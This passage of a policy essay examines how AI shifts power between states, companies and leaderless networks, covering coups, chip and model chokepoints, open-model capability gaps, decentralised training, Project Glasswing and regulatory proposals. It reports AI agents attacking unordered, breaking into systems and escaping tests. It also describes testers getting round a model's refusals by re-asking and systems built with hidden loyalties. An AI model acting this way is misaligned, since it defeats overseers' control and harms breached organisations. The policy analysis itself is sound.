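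*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster version, in which a few people, or even one, seize power using AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, weapons design and hacking. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. The head of an AI company could build systems that seem to obey the law but secretly serve him. Or a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force, because AI could do the strikers' work.

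This victory over the state would be very different from the one Arquilla and Ronfeldt imagined. A tiny group would win by taking command of a hierarchy that no longer had enough people in it to stop the group by disobeying. How likely this is depends on whether AI can replace the soldiers, officials and taxpayers rulers rely on.

Soldiers matter most in an uprising. Mubarak and Hasina fell after their armies declined to shoot protesters to clear the streets, and an army of obedient machines would not have refused. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, objects that "seeing is not enforcing". AI can tell a ruler where the protesters are, but he still needs people to stop them, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. Iran's government needed armed men to do this, some of them from foreign militias.

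Lian's objection holds as long as people do the enforcing, and no government has enough armed robots to police a capital city without people. A ruler who had enough robots would also have to trust them. In July 2026 OpenAI could not stop hundreds of its own agents from cooperating in an attack it had never ordered. A robot army with that problem would be as risky for the ruler as a mutinous human one. Davidson and colleagues would reply that better methods of control would make their scenario more likely.

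Officials are easier to replace with AI than soldiers, since much of their work takes place on a screen. They also restrain rulers by delaying orders or leaking documents. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that this works because politicians cannot see everything their officials do, and that AI is making officials' work more visible by combining records once kept in separate systems. China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for offences such as embezzlement and nepotism. According to Gunitsky, local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored.

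Gunitsky, who developed the argument with the security expert Bruce Schneier, thinks that a ruler who automates his officials' work will depend instead on the engineers who build, repair and retrain the systems. He will not understand their work well enough to check it, and they could delay a warning or make a camera network fail on the day of a coup. Gunitsky compares them to the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who ended up choosing emperors. Russia seems to have recognised how much it needs such people. When technology workers began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government offered them cheap mortgages and exempted them from conscription.

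Most autocracies cannot build frontier models and will have to rent them. OpenAI and the American company Oracle will operate the data centre on which the UAE's plans rely, so the American government will have some say over the UAE's automated government. This dependence is a strong objection to the idea that AI could let a ruler depend on nobody. It offers less comfort to the ruler's subjects, because a few dozen well-paid engineers are easier to keep loyal than 100,000 clerks and have less in common with protesters.

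Taxpayers are the slowest to replace. Kulveit and colleagues compare the danger with "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and can ignore citizens because they do not need their taxes. A government that taxed the profits of AI companies might come to resemble these states. But wages still make up about 60 per cent of American national income, a share that has barely changed in a century. Voters would also have years to notice the change and defend themselves. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that the institutions meant to protect voters can be turned against them, as when tobacco companies used their money for decades to influence the law and public opinion.

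Scholars also disagree about how far oil makes governments unaccountable. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo traced countries' histories back to 1800 in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that reliance on oil and minerals did not make countries more autocratic over the long run. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did begin to hinder democracy after governments took the revenue from foreign companies in the 1970s. Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. If AI revenue works the same way, its effect will depend heavily on whether a country has strong institutions before the money arrives, and whether the profits go to its own treasury or to a company abroad.

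## Who controls the AI that a network would use?

Most leaderless networks will use AI that a company has built, as will governments that plan to automate their offices. How freely networks can use this AI depends on who can refuse them service, monitor them or cut them off at any stage from making the chips to delivering an answer.

### From chips to models

Advanced AI needs specialised chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used ones. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the most advanced machines it uses come only from ASML, a Dutch firm. These companies can refuse a customer, and their governments can forbid a sale. After the sale, the manufacturer normally can't see what the buyer runs on a chip or switch the chip off.

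A group that cannot afford to buy chips can rent them from a cloud company. The company knows who is paying and how many chips they use, and it can close the account, but it sees much less of what they are computing. There are also many places to rent, so a customer whom one company turns away can try another. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

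Training a frontier model is much harder without permission, because it takes a huge number of chips working together for weeks or months. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems, and that the cost of the leading models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. The developer decides which requests the model should refuse and whether to publish its weights (also called parameters), the file of numbers that training produces.

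A group can then use a model in three main ways.

| Way of using a model | Who can refuse? | Who can monitor? | Who can withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model through its developer | The developer | The developer, which receives every request | The developer, for one user or for everyone |
| Open-weight model on rented chips | The cloud company | The cloud company, mainly through payment and usage records | The cloud company, but the group can run the same model elsewhere |
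| Open-weight model on the group's own chips | Nobody, once the group has the file | Nobody, unless the police get into the computer | Nobody |

A developer's customers can lose a model abruptly, as they did after the American export order of June 2026. The Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, even one living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody. Businesses and government offices in allied countries lost access without warning.

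Once a model's weights are public, its developer can't control who uses it or how. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that monitoring, filters and bans work only while the developer controls access. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got round this by asking again a few times.

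Like Gnutella, an open model has no central server for a court to shut down. But its users still rely on companies for the next model, which is harder to replace than an easy-to-install program.

### How far behind are open models?

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, although the size of the gap depends on the test. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found in May 2026 that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. That is 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

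The gap is wider in hacking. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open models of early and mid-2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the latest measurement, from October 2026, puts its successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

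These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a gap of four to six months on tests with published questions and eight to ten months on tests with unpublished ones, probably because published questions end up in the text that developers use to train models. The measurements also start from a closed model's release date, so they leave out the stronger models that the leading companies have not released.

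In July 2026, AISI and CAISI tested models on breaking into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got to step 17 on average, while the leading American models got to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

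### What does a strong open model cost to run?

Anyone can download a large open model, but few people own a computer that can run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, which is common, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, and the chips have to hold all of it in memory to run it at a useful speed. A standard server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips holds 0.64 terabytes, so Kimi K3 needs at least three servers, or 24 chips. At an illustrative rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, they would cost $60 an hour, or about $43,000 a month. A ransomware gang or a small firm could easily pay this, but a protest group probably could not.

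It rarely needs to, because cloud companies run open models for many customers at once and charge by the amount of text processed. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A team of twenty agents, each making one such attempt, would cost about $1,700 with Opus, $920 with GLM-5.2 and $24 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro was the weakest of these models, and did worse than a mid-range Claude model released seven months earlier.

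A group that wants privacy but has little money can run a smaller model on its own computer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models that were at most a year old. Buying the card leaves no record with an AI company, and no company can later change the model or take it away.

### What a steady gap means

Suppose that open models stay exactly four months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index, and that some attack needs a score of 160. If closed models reach 160 in June, their developers can refuse to help with the attack, but open models reach 160 in October, and after that nobody can refuse. In this case, restricting the ability delays its spread by four months.

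By October the closed models have reached 168, so the people who can use them are still eight points ahead, and will be the following October too. If progress doubled to four points a month, open models would still reach any given score four months after the closed models do, but the closed models' lead would grow to 16 points.

The delayed spread matters more for attacks that need only a fixed level of ability, because the target doesn't get harder to attack while the attacker's tools improve. A clinic that never updates its software is as easy to break into in October as in June. It gains nothing from a better model at a bank or an intelligence agency unless somebody uses that model to protect the clinic. Biological weapons may be similar, since a pathogen can cause an epidemic without being better than anyone else's, although would-be attackers still need laboratory skills that chatbots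 did little to teach novices in 2025. In these cases the gap helps defenders only by giving them time to prepare. AISI makes the same point about hacking, calling the time before open models catch up a short window for defenders.

The lead matters more in contests where each side responds to the other. A bank's security team can use a newer model to find and fix flaws before a gang's older model finds them. Secret police looking for dissidents and a social media company looking for fake accounts have a similar advantage over opponents who use open models. The richer side can also run more copies, so a state with 10,000 agents could beat a network with 20 even if both used the same model.

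If Kimi K3 has a one-in-ten chance of completing the simulated attack, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9^10). That is about the same as the best closed models' chance in one attempt. The simulated network had no defenders, so the attacker could keep trying. A real security team might notice the first failure and block the route, which would make the other nine attempts much less likely to succeed.

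Software updates fall between the two. A company may publish the code that repairs a flaw before users receive the update, and a skilled attacker can work backwards from the repair to the flaw. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this for six releases of the Firefox web browser, producing working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had repaired each flaw before GLM-5.3 produced an attack, but users still waiting for the update were unprotected.

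Small defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, replies that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument is stronger for software that one company can update for all its users, and Papadatos's is stronger for hospitals.

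### Could a network train its own model?

To avoid depending on any supplier, a network would have to train its own model. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that pool their computers over the internet. Only community training could weaken existing control over AI, because governments can detect a few big data centres much more easily than thousands of scattered computers.

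The main technical obstacle is communication. Chips that train a model together normally exchange corrections after every step, over connections thousands of times faster than a home internet line. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 this way would take 5,000 years at an ordinary home upload speed. Developers have got round this by letting each computer take many steps alone before it sends a compressed summary of its changes. Participants training Covenant-72B exchanged summaries every 30 steps and compressed them more than 146-fold, which together reduced traffic more than 4,000-fold.

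The table compares the main public training runs with Grok 4's, the largest that Epoch AI knew of. I estimated the computation for the first four using a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one.

| Model | Organiser | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved contributors |
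| Consilience | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | Approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | Anyone with at least eight top-end chips |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | Anyone, mostly with consumer graphics cards |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Not published | Not published | 5 × 10^26 | Company data centres only |

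Grok 4, which dates from July 2025, took about a thousand times as much computation to train as Covenant-72B. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post, puts the largest training runs of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, which would be more than 2,500 times as much as Covenant-72B took.

Decentralised training does work, though. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that their model scored 67.1 per cent on a standard test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023 and trained on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6 per cent. The earlier decentralised models INTELLECT-1 and Consilience scored 32.7 and 24.2 per cent. Covenant-72B was therefore a big advance, but it reached roughly the level of a good open model from nearly three years before.

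Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a training run that looks more like a leaderless network. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' computers helped train Pluralis-8B, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times in total. The run was 63 per cent as efficient as one on data-centre chips. No contributor held the whole model, since each computer worked on only one of its seven sections.

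Even these projects had central points of control. A single program determined which computers could join the Pluralis-8B run, and Pluralis hosted the services that saved and monitored it. Covenant's participants exchanged their summaries through storage rented from Cloudflare, and a validator scored the contributions and chose which to use. Some gatekeeping is hard to avoid, because a stranger who joins a training run can submit useless or harmful changes. Prime Intellect has partly returned to centralised training. More than 800 computers helped to improve an open model from Alibaba, a Chinese company, for INTELLECT-2, but Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

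Epoch AI calculated that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that it will, because the organisers would have to attract far more chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could at its peak have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4 in 100 days. Bitcoin has attracted about $30 billion of equipment, enough for a frontier run, but Bitcoin pays the people who supply the equipment.

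### What governments can cut off

Governments can use the concentration of chips and models as Farrell and Newman described for banking and the internet. Since 2022 the United States has barred China from buying the most advanced AI chips, though it approved exports of Nvidia's second-most advanced chip in December 2025, according to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* illustrates China's chip shortage with a large data centre in Inner Mongolia that Huawei equipped with its own chips. The centre has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

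Chinese developers have found ways round the controls. CNAS (2026) lists smuggling chips, using data centres abroad, and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). The House Select Committee on China makes similar accusations about smuggling and distillation in *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on the remote use of chips abroad.

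American chip controls are aimed at the Chinese state and its companies, but they also affect small groups everywhere, because the strongest open models are Chinese. Open models are not far behind closed ones so far, but they would fall further behind if the controls slowed Chinese developers. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that publishing models helps Chinese companies, because wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. Developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. If Luong is right, the chip shortage gives Chinese companies another reason to keep publishing their models.

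In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found that Chinese open models were already in wide use across the American economy because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. They also found that no American open model matched them on price and performance. Their case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the committees' warning that removing the models later could take years and cost billions, as it did with telecoms equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE.

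The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) relays the House report's finding that Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on computers in the United States. One assistant handles about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb has not paid a Chinese developer, so Alibaba has no account to close. Alibaba also does not receive the conversations. The committees are more convincing when they warn that a model may behave in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. Companies could also come to depend on a supply of new models that they do not control.

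Washington has little control over who uses Qwen. In June it was able to order Anthropic to stop serving foreigners because Anthropic held the weights. To stop the use of Qwen, it would have to find and instruct each American company that runs a copy, and the committees found much of that use hard to track. It could do this with Airbnb, but probably not with a criminal gang.

China's government could affect the supply of new models more directly, because the companies that publish the strongest ones are Chinese. It could, for example, require companies to get a licence before releasing a model's weights. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that Beijing and Washington have both shown the legal power and the political will to decide which other countries may use their most advanced systems. But Beijing has a reason to hold back. The House committees found that it deliberately backs the spread of open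 models to make other countries more dependent on China.

If Chinese companies stopped publishing models, a network could keep using the ones it had already downloaded. Any attack that needed no stronger model would remain possible. But the network would fall a month further behind its best-equipped opponents every month until another developer published a stronger model.

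## What should governments and AI developers do?

If Beijing stopped Chinese companies from publishing strong AI models, ransomware gangs would not get the next ones, but neither would protest movements, small firms and hospitals that could use them to find holes in their own software. Most policies on AI misuse involve a similar trade-off. Keeping dangerous abilities from small groups leaves more power with states and a few large firms, while spreading ability, for example by publishing a model's weights, reduces that power but makes it impossible to deny criminals access to the model.

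The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a technology should spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, but not if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. An engineered virus belongs in the second group because it multiplies while scientists are still looking for a cure. A web browser that updates itself often is closer to the first. Hendrycks and colleagues also put power grids and waterworks in the second group, because some run software that nobody has patched for years.

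By that rule, governments should restrict a short list of abilities and use the time this gains to repair whatever those abilities threaten. Whoever enforces the restrictions needs limits too. Governments and developers have started on all of this, mostly without binding laws.

### Restricting access

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They think that rival states can deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects, but that nobody can reliably deter terrorists. They therefore want states to limit what terrorists can obtain, as states already do with uranium and the ingredients of nerve gas. The plan assumes that rival governments can cooperate against small groups. After the Soviet Union collapsed, for example, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical materials.

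The plan starts with controls on chips. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, inspectors would count the chips in data centres, and cameras would monitor them between visits. A chip could estimate its position from how long signals take to reach known landmarks, and switch itself off in the wrong country. It could also need regular digital permission to keep working.

The comparison with uranium fits chips better than models. A thief can copy a model's weights endlessly and leave the original in place, whereas stolen uranium can't be copied and leaves its owner's stock short. Control over chips affects training much more than use. Inspectors could easily find the data centres that train frontier models, but the 24 rented chips that can run Kimi K3 would not stand out. Cloud companies could screen customers who rent that few, but that would mean screening a great many ordinary businesses.

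Hendrycks and colleagues accept that AI companies can't keep out a superpower's spies without crippling themselves, but think companies can keep out terrorists and catch employees who want to leak a model. They also want governments to agree that nobody may publish the weights of a model as capable as an expert virologist.

Governments could check compliance with such an agreement more easily than with the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme, but nobody can secretly publish a model for everyone to download. Agreeing on where to draw the line would be harder. OpenAI's o3 was already beating expert virologists on a written test in 2025, so some open models have probably crossed any line based on written tests by now. Yet AI did little that summer to help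 novices in the laboratory. A line based on laboratory results would mean more, but such trials take weeks, and developers release new models every few months.

Developers have more control over the models they host. They can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, and give wider access to customers who verify their identity, so that a virologist gets help that an anonymous user does not. Anthropic's experience suggests that these measures help but miss some dangerous requests. Its filters confined the bird flu researcher to its weakest models but let through some of the Yemeni cell's requests about rockets.

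The American government has mostly relied on cooperation. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, developers can let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). Alston & Bird notes in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) that the order disclaims any power to require a licence. However, the export order on Anthropic's models that same month showed that the government could still use trade law to block a model.

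Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a requirement can be enforced only to the extent that the responsible agency has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that licensing suits AI, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to recognise it. They would prefer to make developers partly liable by default when someone uses their models to cause great harm.

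Critics can say that restriction gains only a few months because open models catch up quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree, but say those months give policymakers time to make society harder to hurt. The value of the delay therefore depends on how people use it.

### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. To use the months before others caught up, it withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a scheme called Project Glasswing.

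The scheme takes advantage of the same concentration that gives states their chokepoints. Because thousands of organisations rely on the same few programs, repairing one at the source protects everyone who installs the update, including organisations with no connection to Anthropic. The scheme also assumes that attackers will soon have equally good models. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, warned that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely. Eighteen days later, Anthropic nevertheless launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

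The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. Security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious in these projects. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated.

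Repairs to the open-source projects have lagged far behind. The table compares Anthropic's figures for May, as recorded on the security mailing list Openwall (2026), with Anthropic's figures for November (Anthropic, 2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 1,596 | 5,087 |
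| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a fix | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a fix doubled, but the backlog tripled. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company had stopped counting some duplicates, which makes the November figures look slightly better than they would have under the old method. More than 3,000 of the reports also went out without an outside check, so some of the flaws may not be real.

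VulnCheck (2026) gave a much harsher account in September, calculating that 0.8 per cent of Anthropic's 26,153 findings had a fix. Most of those findings were guesses that had not yet been reviewed. Among those that had reached maintainers, the rate was about 9 per cent (202 of 2,298), which is still poor. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without giving details.

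There is good reason to withhold the details, because attackers can exploit a published flaw until users install the repair. The software industry normally waits 90 days before publishing. Anthropic partly answers the complaint by publishing a digital fingerprint of each finding at the start. When it later publishes the full finding, anyone can check it against the fingerprint to see whether Anthropic has changed the text.

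The slow repairs to open-source software have more to do with its reliance on volunteers than with AI. Companies that used a public Claude model to check their own code fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and they could tell their employees to do the work. Nobody can give that order to open-source volunteers, several of whom asked Anthropic to slow down. This weakness of peer production matters much more when AI can find thousands of flaws. The obvious remedy is for governments and AI developers to pay people to maintain widely used software, which would cost little compared with a data centre.

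The head start may already be over. By Epoch AI's measurement, the best open model in October was about as good at hacking as the closed models of March or April, when Glasswing began. At the start of November, nearly nine in ten of the flaws reported to open-source projects still had no known fix. This is a reason to fix flaws faster rather than abandon the approach, because the flaws existed before Anthropic looked for them and attackers with equally good models would have found many of them.

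### Making attacks do less harm

Giving defenders a head start still requires somebody to choose the defenders. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes avoiding that choice by speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and better ways of checking what is true online. His argument is partly political. People who can easily defend themselves have less need for a powerful protector, and he points to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to conquer. Buterin's starting point is the opposite of Hendrycks and colleagues', because he worries about strong states as well as terrorists.

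Resilience avoids much of the trade-off for that reason. A clean-air system in a school works the same way whether a virus came from a terrorist, an army or an animal. In the earlier formula for expected harm, resilience lowers the success rate and severity of attacks without anyone having to find the attackers.

Encouragingly, ransomware victims pay far less often than they did in 2019, partly because more of them have good backups. This happened without anyone taking ransomware away from the gangs. The number of attacks has not fallen, though, so victims without backups are no safer than before.

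For biology the evidence is mixed. Moderna designed its covid vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but testing it and getting emergency approval in the United States took eleven more months. Hendrycks and colleagues would take this as support for their view that cures come too late. The delay is also a reason to have masks, air filters and tests ready, since they work against new viruses.

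A plotter would also have difficulty getting the biological material, and this is where governments can act most cheaply. Laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialist companies, many of which compare each order with the genes of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. But in a test published in 2024 by Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised fragments of the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. In 2025, Microsoft researchers found that AI could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97 per cent of the redesigned versions most likely to work.

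Screening can improve quickly, but it only helps where companies use it. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal money to buy only from companies that screen, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to rewrite the rules. A plotter without federal funding could choose a supplier that doesn't screen. A rule covering every seller would close this gap, but it would also turn the sellers into a chokepoint, so this part of resilience still involves the trade-off.

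Buterin has accepted that resilience might come too slowly. In *d/acc: One Year Later* (2025), he considered an emergency brake on the world's large AI chips, which would stop unless several international bodies signed a new permission each week, covering every chip or none. Hendrycks and colleagues also want chips that need permission, but under their scheme officials could switch off one buyer's chips and leave another's running. A government could use that power against a terrorist group or a political rival, whereas Buterin's brake could not single out either.

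### Sharing reports of misuse

Arquilla and Ronfeldt advised governments to fight networks by forming networks of their own, and the advice now applies to AI developers too. OpenAI has seen influence groups use several companies' models for different stages of their work. Suppose a man asks one company's chatbot for a list of a hospital's managers, another's for a convincing email that appears to come from its IT department, and a third's for a program that copies patient records. Each request could be innocent, but a company that knew about all three would probably close his account.

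Competition law makes companies wary of sharing reports of threats, since rivals who swap information about customers can look like a cartel. In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill with colleagues in the House to let developers share these reports and coordinate their responses. The bill includes protections against anti-competitive behaviour, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026). The June executive order also set up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity, a central point for such reports, according to *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* (Austin and Barsky, 2026).

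The best evidence for this approach comes from police work. McChrystal's force in Iraq raided far more often once its units and partner agencies shared information, and the TorNado arrests also depended on cooperation between countries. The approach also assumes that members of the network will report their own failures, which is less certain. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal in June 2026, and the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and the FRONTIER and SAFE AI proposals in Congress would do the same in the United States.

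Reporting a software flaw to a government can also do damage. The US National Security Agency knew about a flaw in Microsoft Windows for about five years and used it for spying. Hackers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting it and published the tool in 2017. Within weeks, criminals or spies had built it into WannaCry, ransomware that disrupted hospitals across Britain. A developer that reports a flaw to its government has to trust officials not to keep it secret for their own use.

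Anthropic and OpenAI have each found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they said they had told the American government first and were withholding their methods. The National Security Agency had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move quickly to newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the finding after an American briefing. These companies and agencies form roughly the kind of network that Arquilla and Ronfeldt had in mind. It protects the public only if its members put repair first, and outsiders can't check that while the methods stay secret. A fixed deadline for telling the makers of affected products, like the industry's 90 days, would reduce the risk that members put other aims first.

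If developers share a blacklist of users, one company's mistake could shut an innocent person out of every major model. Sharing the evidence and letting each company decide for itself would be slower but fairer, as would giving users a right of appeal.

### Limiting what states and developers may do

Restrictions, early access and shared reports all give more power to the organisations that already have the strongest models. Supporters of the fifth approach see those hierarchies as a danger in themselves. Davidson and colleagues fear that a few people could use AI to seize power. They propose that developers write rules on how their own leaders may use AI and audit their models for hidden loyalties. Governments should buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no single company could subvert all of those systems.

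They also want developers to share their strongest systems with a range of institutions. This is compatible with what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, because a developer can give access to legislators, courts, auditors and outside researchers without publishing the weights.

Of the laws in force, the EU's AI Act does the most to limit how states use AI. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring, the mass collection of face images from the internet to build recognition databases, and predicting who will commit a crime from profiling alone. It also restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. But it exempts national security, so it doesn't cover the agencies with the most powerful tools.

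One American case suggests that governments can limit surveillance with little loss of security, although officials often warn that limits will leave them helpless against terrorists. After Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, an official oversight board looked for a case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation and found none. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. Some other surveillance programmes were more useful, so the case supports examining each power separately.

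For AI developers, the main American instrument so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The companies have promised to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to set minimum standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

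Three proposals in Congress would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them, and the table lists them beside the two existing instruments.

| Instrument | Who checks the models? | Could the government block one? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Yes, in the EU market | Law, with these powers since August 2026 |
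| White House accord | The company and an auditor it hires | No | Signed, voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Yes | Bill, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Yes, by refusing approval | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes | Discussion draft |

The EU's penalties are heavy enough to matter to a large company. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so one with €20 billion in sales would risk €600 million. An American draft bill from June would have set a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Commission has not yet used its power to fine developers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to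 open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most control. Developers would have to meet official safety standards and would be liable when their models harmed third parties without being instructed to. Officials could limit how fast a company increased its models' abilities and require people to oversee the work. States could still pass stronger laws, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A regulator with so much power over a handful of companies could be tempted to favour its friends, and fifty states with their own powers would make such favouritism harder.

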